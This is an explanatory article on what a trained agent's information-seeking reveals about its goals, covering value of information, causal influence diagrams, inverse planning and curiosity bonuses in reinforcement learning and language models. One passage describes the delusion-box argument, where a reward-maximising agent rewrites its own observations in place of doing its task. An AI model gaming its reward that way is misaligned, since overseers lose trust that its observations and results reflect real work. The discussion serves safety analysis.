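# Curiosity or concern: what information-seeking shows about a trained agent's goals

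## What could an agent's search for information reveal about its goal?

An agent seeks information when it gives up something, such as time, energy or money, to observe a part of its surroundings that it cannot yet see. A doctor does this by ordering a scan before choosing a treatment, and a robot does it by driving up to a corner to look round it. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) traces the subject in artificial intelligence back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

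Observers tend to treat such behaviour as evidence about goals, reasoning that an agent that gave something up to look must care about what it looked at. Liu and colleagues (2017) found that even infants infer which objects a character prefers from the effort it willingly makes to reach them. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark for psychological reasoning in machines, turns this finding into a test for computer models.

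Developers may likewise be tempted to infer a trained AI system's goal from the information it seeks, because they cannot simply look the goal up. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates why the goal matters with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb. The drone's beliefs matter too, since a drone with a harmless goal and a faulty map may set the pizza down in traffic. An outsider cannot see the drone's goal or its beliefs.

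But a search for information can have several causes. Developers often want their agents to explore, so some add a training reward for encountering something new, being surprised or learning. An agent trained this way may open every closed door it passes, even if its goal doesn't depend on what is behind any of them.

### Acting without seeing everything

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions and receives a numerical score, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Extrinsic reward is the score for the task itself. Intrinsic reward, or a curiosity bonus, is an extra score that the algorithm computes from the agent's own experience. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps everything the agent has seen and done so far to its next action, possibly with some randomness.

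Most interesting environments are only partially observable. In the standard model, which Levine sets out, the world is in some state at each step, and the agent receives an imperfect observation of that state and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old one, the action and chance. A hidden state is a fact about the world that the agent cannot see when it must act. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states. An ideal agent updates this belief by first working out how the world has probably changed since the last step, then correcting the result by Bayes' rule when the new observation arrives.

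A small example shows all of these parts. An agent tends a plant behind a closed hatch. Each day the soil is dry with probability 0.3, independently of the day before. The agent can open the hatch to look, and then it decides whether to water. A plant in dry soil dies without water, while a plant in moist soil lives either way. A live plant at the end of the day is worth 10 and a dead one nothing. Watering subtracts 2 from the day's total, and opening the hatch also subtracts some amount. A dead plant is replaced overnight, so each day is a separate problem. The agent's belief that the soil is dry starts at 0.3 every morning, and opening the hatch moves it to 0 or 1.

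### What a goal can be about

Saying that a program "cares about" something is shorthand. Levine defends it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, that for some systems, though hardly for calculators, talking about goals and beliefs is a useful way to describe and predict what they do. Saying that the plant-tending agent cares about the plant means that its choices depend on what happens to the plant in the way they would if it were trying to keep the plant alive.

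A goal of that sort is a world-state goal. Whether the agent has achieved it depends on the state of the world, even if the agent never finds out. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, illustrates the idea with his dogs. They are out of his sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes that they are resting because he hears nothing. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he can judge it without seeing them at that moment by using his mental model of the house, which is based on past observations.

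An observation-based goal concerns only what the agent's sensors show. An agent that aims to have a healthy plant in its camera image would do just as well with a photograph of one propped in front of the lens. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised this worry with the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Hibbard summarises their argument. Suppose the box can deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while working without it brings less than 1 on average. The more the agent explores, the surer it can become that the box exists. At some point it expects more reward from using the box than from working, and a reward-maximising agent switches to the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

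Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then applies the utility function to the model's states, weighting each by its probability. For the plant, utility is 10 times the probability that the plant is alive, given everything the agent has seen and done. An agent that neither looks nor waters scores the day at 7, because the plant survives with probability 0.7. Putting a photograph in front of the lens doesn't change the score, as long as the agent's model represents it as a photograph. Hibbard acknowledges that the designer must describe the plant well enough to match something in a model the agent has yet to learn. He argues from two examples and offers no general proof.

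An agent may also seek information because it values knowledge itself. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge-seeking agents, theoretical agents whose utility function replaces external reward and motivates them to learn about their environment. They appeal to theorists partly because knowledge is an objective quantity once you fix a class of models and a starting belief, whereas a reward signal is an arbitrary choice. Such an agent would open the hatch to learn about the soil, regardless of whether the plant lived or died.

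A single agent can combine these motives. Levine compares two mathematical models of agency. In the first, from economics, the agent maximises expected utility and values information only because it leads to better decisions. In the second, a model from neuroscience called active inference, the agent scores a plan by how well the coming observations match the ones it would like to receive, plus how much it expects to learn from them about the hidden state. The second term values learning directly. Levine describes it as a substitute for planning that takes less computation, since an agent that looks only one step ahead and likes to learn can get some of the benefits of fully calculating how the knowledge will later be useful. Curiosity and concern can therefore be hard to separate even in a mathematical model, because an agent may value information because it tends to serve the goal, and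 still seek it when it does not.

Knowing the reward that developers used to train an agent often doesn't settle what its goal is. Levine points out that an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not adopt its reward as its goal, especially when it later works in an environment unlike the one it trained in. He cites Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) and experiments by Langosco and colleagues. In the plant example, suppose the developers reward live plants and subtract some reward for watering and a little for each look. Over the whole of training, the routine that earns the most reward is to open the hatch and water if the soil is dry. A network that cares about the plant and one that has learned only the routine will both follow it and collect exactly the same reward, so training on that reward doesn't favour either. Likewise, training with a curiosity bonus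 may or may not produce a curious agent.

### What a look is worth

If an agent does look because of a goal, how much should it be willing to pay? Ronald Howard gave the standard answer in 1966, and van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, state it as a difference between two maxima:

value of information = (best expected utility if the agent observes X before it acts) − (best expected utility if it does not)

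Their simplest case is a game in which the agent guesses how a fair coin landed, earning 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin before guessing always earns 1, while one that doesn't earns at most 0.5 on average, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

The plant takes a little more arithmetic. Before subtracting the price of looking, the sensible strategies pay as follows.

| Strategy | If the soil is dry (0.3) | If the soil is moist (0.7) | Expected |
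|---|---|---|---|
| Do not look, never water | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Do not look, always water | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Look, water only if dry | 8 | 10 | 9.4 |

Without looking, the agent does best by watering every day, which gives it 8. If it looks, it can expect 9.4. Looking is therefore worth 1.4, so the agent should look even if doing so subtracts 1.2, because it can still expect 8.2 instead of 8.

The 1.4 is the average amount of water a look saves, since it saves 2 units on the seven days in ten when the soil is moist. It saves no plants, because watering every day already keeps them all alive. The look is therefore useful only to an agent that cares about both the plant and saving water. An agent that cared only about the plant would water every day without opening the hatch, and one that didn't care about the plant would never water, so it would have no reason to look either.

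A look can also be worth less when the agent is more uncertain. When the probability of dry soil is above 0.2, an agent that can't look waters every day. Looking saves it the cost of needless watering, so a look is worth 2 times the probability that the soil is moist. Below 0.2, an agent that can't look never waters. Looking lets it rescue the plant on dry days, so a look is worth 8 times the probability that the soil is dry. The value of a look peaks at 1.6 when the probability of dry soil is 0.2, and is only 1.0 at 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain. An agent that acts on the value of information will therefore pay 1.2 for a look when the probability is between 0.15 and 0.4, but not when it is 0.5. An agent that is simply drawn to whatever it is most unsure about has its strongest reason to look when the probability is 0.5.

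Without the watering can, the plant lives with probability 0.7 whatever the agent does. The day is worth 7 with or without a look, so the value of information is zero. Looking would also subtract 1.2, leaving the agent with 5.8. The value of information would still be zero if the agent cared only about the plant, or if the plant were worth a thousand instead of ten. Psychologists call such information non-instrumental because it cannot change any choice that bears on the goal. A failure to look is therefore poor evidence of indifference, since the agent may care deeply about the plant but be unable to help it.

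A look can also help the agent on later days. If the soil stayed dry for a week at a time, Monday's look would inform Tuesday's watering, and if the agent did not yet know how often the soil is dry, each look would help it find out. The daily redraw and the known probability of 0.3 rule out both effects. Without them, an observer could easily mistake a look meant to improve later decisions for curiosity.

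### Reading the incentive off a diagram

We rarely know the exact payoffs for a real system, but we can often tell whether observing something could help at all just from knowing what influences what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows stand for causal influence and nodes are of three kinds: decisions, utilities (the quantities that the agent tries to make large) and everything else. An arrow into a decision marks something that the agent sees before deciding. Analysts first developed influence diagrams to help people decide well. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system that optimises a given objective would have reason to observe or control.

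For a single decision, their criterion applies to any variable that the decision does not affect. The diagram allows a positive value of information exactly when that variable could give the agent information, beyond what it already sees, about a utility that the decision can influence. If this condition holds, some choice of numbers for the diagram makes the observation valuable; otherwise, none does. The criterion is therefore complete, in that nobody can sharpen it by looking at the arrows alone.

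Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give a pencil-and-paper procedure for checking whether an agent might have reason to observe a variable. You first mark the decision and everything the agent already observes, leaving out the variable itself. You then follow the arrows forward from the decision to a utility, and look for a route from that utility to the variable. The route can go against the arrows through unmarked nodes, and at any unmarked node it can turn and go with them. If it runs forward into a marked node, it turns back against the arrows. If a route reaches the variable, observing it may be worth something.

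Their example is a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is. The program can't observe this directly, but it has the step count from a fitness tracker. Physical activity has a positive value of information, and so does the step count, because it indicates how active the user is. An estimate of walking distance that the tracker calculates from the step count alone has no value of information, because the program already has the step count.

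For the plant, one arrow runs from the soil to the plant's survival and another from watering to survival. Survival is a utility that the decision influences, and the soil affects it directly, so looking at the soil before watering can be valuable. Removing the can deletes the arrow from watering to survival, and the procedure stops immediately because the decision no longer influences any utility. Looking in the evening, after the watering is over, cannot help either, because the agent would be observing a consequence of its decision, and the overnight redraw leaves no later decision that the information could improve.

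The 2019 paper also contains a warning against inferring that an agent cares about whatever it looks at. Dirty gym clothes are a sign of exercise and may reveal some that the tracker missed, so the calorie program has a reason to observe them, but it gains nothing from their being dirty. Similarly, an agent that pays to inspect the soil may not care about soil at all. Even when instrumental reasoning fully explains why an agent looks at something, the look may show only that the thing is connected to something the agent cares about.

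Everitt and colleagues describe the criterion's limits in the 2021 paper. It considers only the diagram's structure, so it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. It also requires knowing the causal relations beforehand, and the diagrams are poorly suited to relations that change over time. A positive result shows only that information could be valuable for some numbers. If water were free, the plant's diagram would keep the same arrows from soil and watering to survival, so the criterion would still be met, but with these particular numbers checking the soil would have no value.

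Opening the hatch is a decision that comes before watering, and most real agents make many decisions in a row. Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the criterion to such cases by repeatedly deleting information arrows that cannot help, until none are left, because one deletion can make another arrow useless. Any arrow from a chance event that remains has a positive value for some choice of numbers. Their proof covers "soluble" diagrams, in which the agent can always work out its best rule for one decision without knowing what rules it followed at earlier ones. An agent that remembers its past observations and decisions always meets this condition. For agents that forget things that matter, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves only part of the corresponding result.

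These results all assume a known goal and show which observations would serve it. Someone studying a trained agent must instead infer its goal from the observations it seeks.

### From behaviour back to goals

The usual method for going the other way is inverse planning. The observer draws up a list of goals that the agent might have, works out how an agent with each goal would probably act, and then applies Bayes' rule:

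P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

An observer can judge how probable a goal is by combining how plausible it was beforehand with how likely it made the observed actions. If the observer assumed the agent was perfectly rational, a single mistake would permanently rule out its true goal. Most models therefore assume a noisily rational agent, which takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. In the common "Boltzmann" form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the time, effort or other resources the agent still expects to need to reach its goal if it takes that action. The agent acts at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the lowest-cost action when β is large.

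*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applies this to agents that cannot see everything. In its puzzles, a player walks through a maze toward one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and the keys may be inside closed boxes. The observer knows neither which gem the player wants nor where the player thinks the keys are, so the model infers both at once. When the player walks away from box 1 and looks into box 3, the model infers that the player expected a key in box 3. Its judgments of statements about the player's beliefs correlated highly with those of human participants, while the multimodal language models used for comparison (GPT-4o and Gemini Pro) failed to match the human ratings. The model treats looking into a box as gathering information that serves the goal. That is reasonable for a puzzle about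 keys, but the four gems are the only goals the model considers, so it would infer that a player who simply liked opening boxes wanted one of the gems.

The plant example raises the same difficulty. Suppose an observer considers only two possible goals, keeping the plant alive at low cost and keeping costs low regardless of the plant. Opening the hatch costs 1.2. For an agent with the plant goal, opening it improves the expected result by 0.2, while for an agent that only minimises cost, it adds 1.2 in cost with no benefit. An observer who sees the hatch open is therefore right to consider the plant goal more likely. But Bayes' rule only divides probability among the goals the observer has listed, so if curiosity isn't one of them, the plant goal gets the probability that curiosity should have had.

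False beliefs and planning errors also make an agent's goal harder to infer. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), human subjects wrote down explanations for an agent's choice of where to eat. Some wrote that the agent preferred one doughnut shop to another, some that it did not know the other shop was open, and some that it wrongly believed a noodle shop was open, all of which fit the same walk. Similarly, an agent that opens the hatch on a day without a watering can might believe the can is still there, or it might have planned badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) allows for bad planning by modelling agents that do a limited amount of search for a plan, act on what they have found and then plan again. The method can infer the intended goal of a player that doubles back for a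 forgotten key, or even of one that can never reach the gem because it used its first key to get closer when it needed to collect two other keys first.

In principle, such methods can reveal a lot about an agent's beliefs if the observer already knows its goal. Levine illustrates a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments, where a hidden factor decides which one works. The experimenter varies the probability of that factor and notes the point at which the agent switches treatment. This switching point shows what the agent believes about the treatments' effects. With enough such interventions, the experimenter can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that matters to the agent's utility. If the observer instead knows the agent's beliefs, a similar method can reveal its goal. The experimenter sets the probability of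 dry soil, tells the agent what it is, keeps the hatch shut, and finds the probability at which the agent starts to water. An agent that starts at 0.2 values the plant five times as much as it values avoiding watering.

If we know neither an agent's goal nor its beliefs, we cannot identify its goal from behaviour alone, because the same actions fit many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. Levine notes that no method can get round this without further assumptions. For example, an agent that will pay up to 1.4 to check the soil, when watering costs 2, may value the plant at 10 and think the soil is dry with probability 0.3. It would have the same limit if it valued the plant at 16 and put the probability at 0.1, because checking would then have a one in ten chance of saving a plant worth 14 after the cost of watering.

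### Explanations that compete for the same look

An agent that gives up 1.2 to open the hatch may have a world-state goal. In that case, it looks to help it make a decision about the plant, and it has no reason to look when no such decision remains. Or it may have an observation-based goal and want a healthy plant in view. That agent has a reason to open the hatch even when it can do nothing for the plant, because an unseen plant, however healthy, does not count toward its goal.

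Training with a curiosity bonus could also instil several quite different drives. An agent drawn to novelty seeks what it has rarely met, and after some hundreds of mornings the view through the hatch is no longer rare. An agent drawn to surprise seeks observations that depart from its predictions, and the soil will always provide these because nobody can predict a daily random draw. An agent drawn to information gain seeks observations that change its beliefs, so what it seeks depends on which beliefs count. It will eventually have learned the fixed rule that the soil is dry three days in ten, but the state of today's soil is a new question every morning. The difference between seeking unpredictability and seeking knowledge is already large in theory. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts agents that maximise entropy, a measure of unpredictability, with agents that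 maximise information gain, and reports that noise in the environment distracts the entropy-seekers from working out what kind of environment they are in.

The simplest explanation is that the agent has learned a habit of looking. It opens the hatch because opening things came before reward often enough in training, and it need not want anything from the look. Such habits are useful, so training is likely to produce them. The agents in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* learned on tasks that they could solve only by searching for scattered fragments of information, and generic information-seeking behaviour improved their performance on tasks with a definite goal. Language models may have acquired something similar. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) reports, from a simulation, that models differ in which information they prefer to seek and that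 these preferences shape how a series of questions unfolds. A developer who sees one of these models ask for another detail cannot yet tell whether the answer matters to any goal the model has.

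## How do rewards for rare or surprising observations make an agent look?

Developers reward agents for exploring mainly because many tasks offer little else to learn from. A training algorithm can strengthen only behaviour that has already earned some reward, and when rewards are sparse, an untrained agent may never earn any. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used a three-dimensional maze where the agent scored 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. From the farthest starting room, the best route took about 350 steps, and a standard learning agent that explored by random moves never found the vest.

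The best-known hard case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and dodges traps across a series of rooms. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

A curiosity bonus gives the algorithm something to work with in the meantime. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the usual arrangement as a sum:

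total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much a new or surprising observation is worth compared with progress on the task. Most developers choose a fixed value for it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the intrinsic part of the reward so that it never depends on hidden properties of the environment. Under this definition, a bonus for the plant-tending agent could depend on what it sees through the open hatch, but not on the soil behind a closed one.

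### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a situation before. The algorithm counts the visits N to each situation and gives a bonus proportional to 1/√N. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain the square root in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. After an agent has tried something N times, the statistical margin of error in its estimate of what follows is proportional to 1/√N. The bonus therefore falls quickly at first and then slowly, to half its initial size by the fourth visit and a tenth by the hundredth, but it never reaches zero.

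A plain tally is useless when the agent sees through a camera or plays from a screen. Almost every image differs from every earlier one by a few pixels, so nearly everything counts as new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model, a program that assigns each possible image a probability based on the images so far. When an image arrives, the algorithm notes the probability ρ that the model gave it. It then trains the model on that image once and notes the new, usually higher probability ρ′. Finally, it works out what tally would have produced the same change. If the image had appeared N̂ times in n̂ observations, then one more appearance would give

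ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

and solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.10. The pseudo-count is 4.4 if one more sighting raises this probability to 0.12, and about 90 if it raises it only to 0.101. The second count is higher because the probability rests on much more experience, so one more sighting changes it very little.

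Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time the chicken got there. It then grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts.

For playing, they used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01). In Montezuma's Revenge, where most published agents had scored close to zero, their agent learned to move through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million. They also added the bonus to a second learning algorithm and trained it on 60 Atari games. The number of games in which it failed to do at least 50% better than random play was 15 without the bonus and 10 with it.

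*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that a pseudo-count bonus fades only if the density model learns more and more slowly over time. If the model always gave the latest image the same weight, each new sighting would shift the probability by a similar amount. The pseudo-count would then level off, and the agent would keep getting a bonus for things it had seen thousands of times.

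### Paying for failed predictions

A second kind of bonus rewards the agent for observations it did not predict. A forward model, a network trained alongside the policy, predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The bonus is proportional to the difference between the predicted and actual observations. The algorithm also trains the forward model on the actual observation, so the bonus shrinks as the agent's surroundings become predictable.

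Pathak and colleagues use leaves moving in a breeze to illustrate the problem with predicting raw pixels. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps earning a bonus for watching leaves that have no bearing on anything it does. Pathak and colleagues instead predict only a summary of each image, which they train to leave out things like the leaves.

An encoder network first turns each image into a short list of numbers, called features. A second network receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. This guess is the inverse-dynamics task, and its errors train the encoder. The encoder comes to represent whatever helps to identify the action, such as a wall getting closer when the agent steps forward, and has no reason to represent the leaves. The forward model then predicts the next features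 from the current features and the action, and the agent earns

intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η is a scaling factor and the bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers.

In the vest maze, starting 270 steps from the goal, the agent without a bonus scored 0% and the agent with this bonus scored 100%. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, though each method had only three runs. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels never succeeded from that distance. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the bonus with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, even from the nearer start. To help, the extra reward therefore had to track what the agent had yet to learn.

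Pathak and colleagues also found that an agent's performance can get worse when it stops earning the bonus. They trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, then continued its training on the third level. The agent soon reached an obstacle it could not pass. It could already predict everything before that point, so it earned almost no bonus, and its policy deteriorated. After this training, it covered an average distance of 97.5 on the third level, compared with 319.3 for the original policy without further training. They compare this to boredom.

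*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out a drawback of the inverse-dynamics trick, which is that the features may leave out important parts of the world that the agent cannot immediately affect. In the plant example, the encoder would probably represent whether the soil is wet, because wet soil helps to show that the agent has just watered. If the agent had no watering can during training, wet soil would not help to show what the agent had done, so the encoder might leave it out and the agent might earn nothing for looking at it. The agent would be earning its bonus from things that its actions change, but an observer might think that it looks at the soil only when it can help the plant.

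### Novelty and surprise

Visit counts measure novelty, while prediction errors measure surprise. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. Something is novel if it matches nothing in memory, and surprising if it differs from what the observer expected. A familiar thing can therefore be surprising, as in their example of finding your car door locked when you thought you had just unlocked it. Something novel will usually surprise an agent that is always predicting what comes next, because the agent will have predicted something else.

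Confusing novelty with surprise affects how scientists interpret behaviour and brain activity. In one common experiment, participants hear a series of identical tones interrupted by an odd sound, such as a cow's moo. Neuroscientists describe the brain's reaction as a response to novelty, but Barto and colleagues point out that the participants had heard cows before and were reacting to a sound they did not expect at that moment.

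Barto and colleagues also object to the machine learning habit of calling an observation novel whenever a model gives it a low probability. An event that has happened once may be unlikely to happen again but still be familiar if it does. Pseudo-counts avoid part of this problem because even an improbable image can reach a high count if the agent watches for long enough.

After a few months of looking, the plant-tending agent would get little reward from a novelty bonus, but a surprise bonus would keep rewarding it for opening the hatch because each day's soil is random.

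### Copying a random network

Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a prediction error to measure novelty. It begins with a target network whose weights are set at random and never change. The target turns any observation into a list of numbers, which have no meaning but are always the same for the same observation. A second network, the predictor, receives the same observation and tries to produce the same numbers. The agent earns the squared difference between the two outputs:

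intrinsic reward = ‖predictor's output − target's output‖²

The algorithm then trains the predictor on the observations the agent has collected. The predictor learns to copy the target on images like these but still copies it poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the bonus is high in new places and fades as they become familiar.

Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell steadily as the number of examples grew, which is how a measure of novelty should behave.

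"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons why a prediction can fail. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the predictor may lack information or be too simple for the task, or training may not have found the best solution. Only the first is a reason to explore. Random network distillation removes the second and third, because the target network's output depends only on the current observation and a predictor of the same design could in principle copy it exactly. The method therefore avoids the most direct form of the attraction to randomness seen in agents that are rewarded when they fail to predict what happens next.

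Burda and colleagues compared the method on six Atari games with two versions of the same learning algorithm, one with no bonus and one with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. The figures are average final scores.

| Game | Random network distillation | No bonus | Next-observation bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
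| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The method became famous for its result on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers knew of no earlier agent that had beaten the average human score on that game without copying human demonstrations or reading the game's internal memory. One longer run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. The bonus gave no advantage on Pitfall! or Solaris.

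Agents that received only the bonus, with no reward from the game, still consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one found 21. They picked up keys and opened doors because doing so led to rooms they had not seen. They did not keep scoring well, because without a reward for points they gained nothing by repeating an action once its result was familiar.

Once agents that received both rewards had collected all the points they knew how to get in Montezuma's Revenge, they sometimes jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations remained rare in the agents' experience because they are hard to reach and survive. Someone watching might think the agent wanted something from the skull.

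In practice, the bonus also encourages mostly short-term exploration. To finish the first level, a player must save two keys for a pair of doors at the end, but other doors are easier to find, and using the keys there earns points immediately. The agents rarely saved both keys because the bonus was too small to make up for the points they would have lost by waiting.

These rewards eventually disappear as the predictor improves. It can become so good at copying the target that the agent gets very little reward even in places it has hardly visited. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of the method's serious drawbacks, along with its dependence on how the random network is set up.

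### Agents trained on curiosity alone

In a large-scale 2018 study, Burda and colleagues tested how well agents could do without any reward for the task, using only curiosity. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for errors in predicting the features of the next observation. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal a lot about the task. In some games, for example, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

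Agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% when they used features from a fixed random network. With large-scale training, a curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like a walk. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies got long enough to break the game's emulator.

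In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. As bricks disappear, the pattern of those remaining becomes more complicated and harder to predict, which earns a curious agent a bonus. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore keeps the ball in play and looks as if it is trying to win, even though it gets no reward for points or survival.

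Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well partly because designers arrange their games so that players keep meeting new things as they progress. Curiosity did not help when the score had little to do with exploring or when the agent explored badly. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play.

### How developers use curiosity bonuses now

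Researchers still use these bonuses in games and simulations, with mixed results. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested two bonuses that reward an agent for finding new things within a single episode. On one task, an agent succeeded consistently only with a bonus. On another, which requires the agent to pick up a cue and remember it, a bonus cut the steps one agent needed from 12.6 million to 0.7 million. On a third, the bonuses made no difference. An agent without memory did no better than chance on the cue task even with a bonus, which can encourage an agent to look for information but doesn't give it the ability to use what it finds.

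*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calls random network distillation an already strong method, but finds that seemingly small choices in its design can matter a great deal. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies it to make the bonus more consistent. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) makes the broader criticism that adding a bonus changes the problem the agent is learning to solve, and that the problem keeps changing as the bonus fades. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs a simple case in which the older count and prediction bonuses still make an agent prefer a random display to an inspection that would teach it something about the world.

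Curiosity bonuses are now also used to train language models, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. A model trained only on whether its final answer is right may settle into a few patterns of reasoning, so developers add a reward for unusual ones. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a small additional network to estimate a pseudo-count for each line of reasoning, and reports significant gains over strong baselines. *CDE* (2025) found that counting similar chains of thought worked poorly because the numerical summaries it used did not distinguish different kinds of reasoning well, so it used signals from the model itself instead. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies random network distillation to a language model's internal activations while it works on mathematics problems.

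*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a language-model agent to answer questions by retrieving passages of text. One version received a reward of 1 only for a correct answer. The other also received 0.1 if it retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved, whether or not they helped to answer the question. The bonus did not appear necessary, as the agent without it improved more. Before training, the model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left the bonus little to add. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000.

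The same measurements can also discourage exploration. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats a high prediction error as a sign that a language model's output is unlike anything the predictor has trained on, and steers away from such outputs. Whether an agent seeks or avoids the unfamiliar depends only on whether the developer adds the error to the reward or subtracts it.

### The plant with a count bonus

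Suppose the agent tending the plant gets no reward from the plant itself, but gets a bonus of 2/√N for its Nth look through the hatch. Each look still reduces its reward by 1.2. The table compares this agent's gains with those of the agent in the earlier calculation, which cares about the plant and about saving water, and for which a look is worth 1.4.

| Look | Bonus | Curious agent's net gain | Plant-caring agent's net gain |
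|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 3rd | 1.15 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10th | 0.63 | −0.57 | 0.20 |
| 100th | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The curious agent opens the hatch on the first two mornings and then stops. The agent that cares about the plant opens it every morning, because it can't learn anything about today's soil from yesterday's look. An observer who watches only the hatch can't tell the two agents apart until the third morning.

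The observer must wait longer when the bonus is larger. The curious agent keeps looking while N is less than the square of the bonus weight divided by the price. With a weight of 2, this limit is 2.8, so the agent looks twice. With a weight of 20, the limit is about 278, so the agent looks every morning for nine months before it stops.

How long the agent keeps looking also depends on what the algorithm counts. In the table, every look through the hatch counts as the same experience. If the algorithm instead keeps separate tallies for dry soil and moist soil, each look has some chance of revealing the less familiar one. An agent that knows the soil is dry three days in ten will usually look four or five times before it stops. An observer who doesn't know how the developers defined the count cannot predict exactly when the agent's curiosity should run out.

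Developers normally add the bonus to the task reward, which makes the two motives harder to tell apart. If the agent is rewarded for live plants as well as for novelty, its first look brings a net gain of 1.4 + 2 − 1.2 = 2.2, and its hundredth brings 0.4. It therefore has reason to look every morning, as an agent without the bonus does. The bonus can still help early in training by getting the agent to open the hatch before it has learned that looking helps it decide whether to water.

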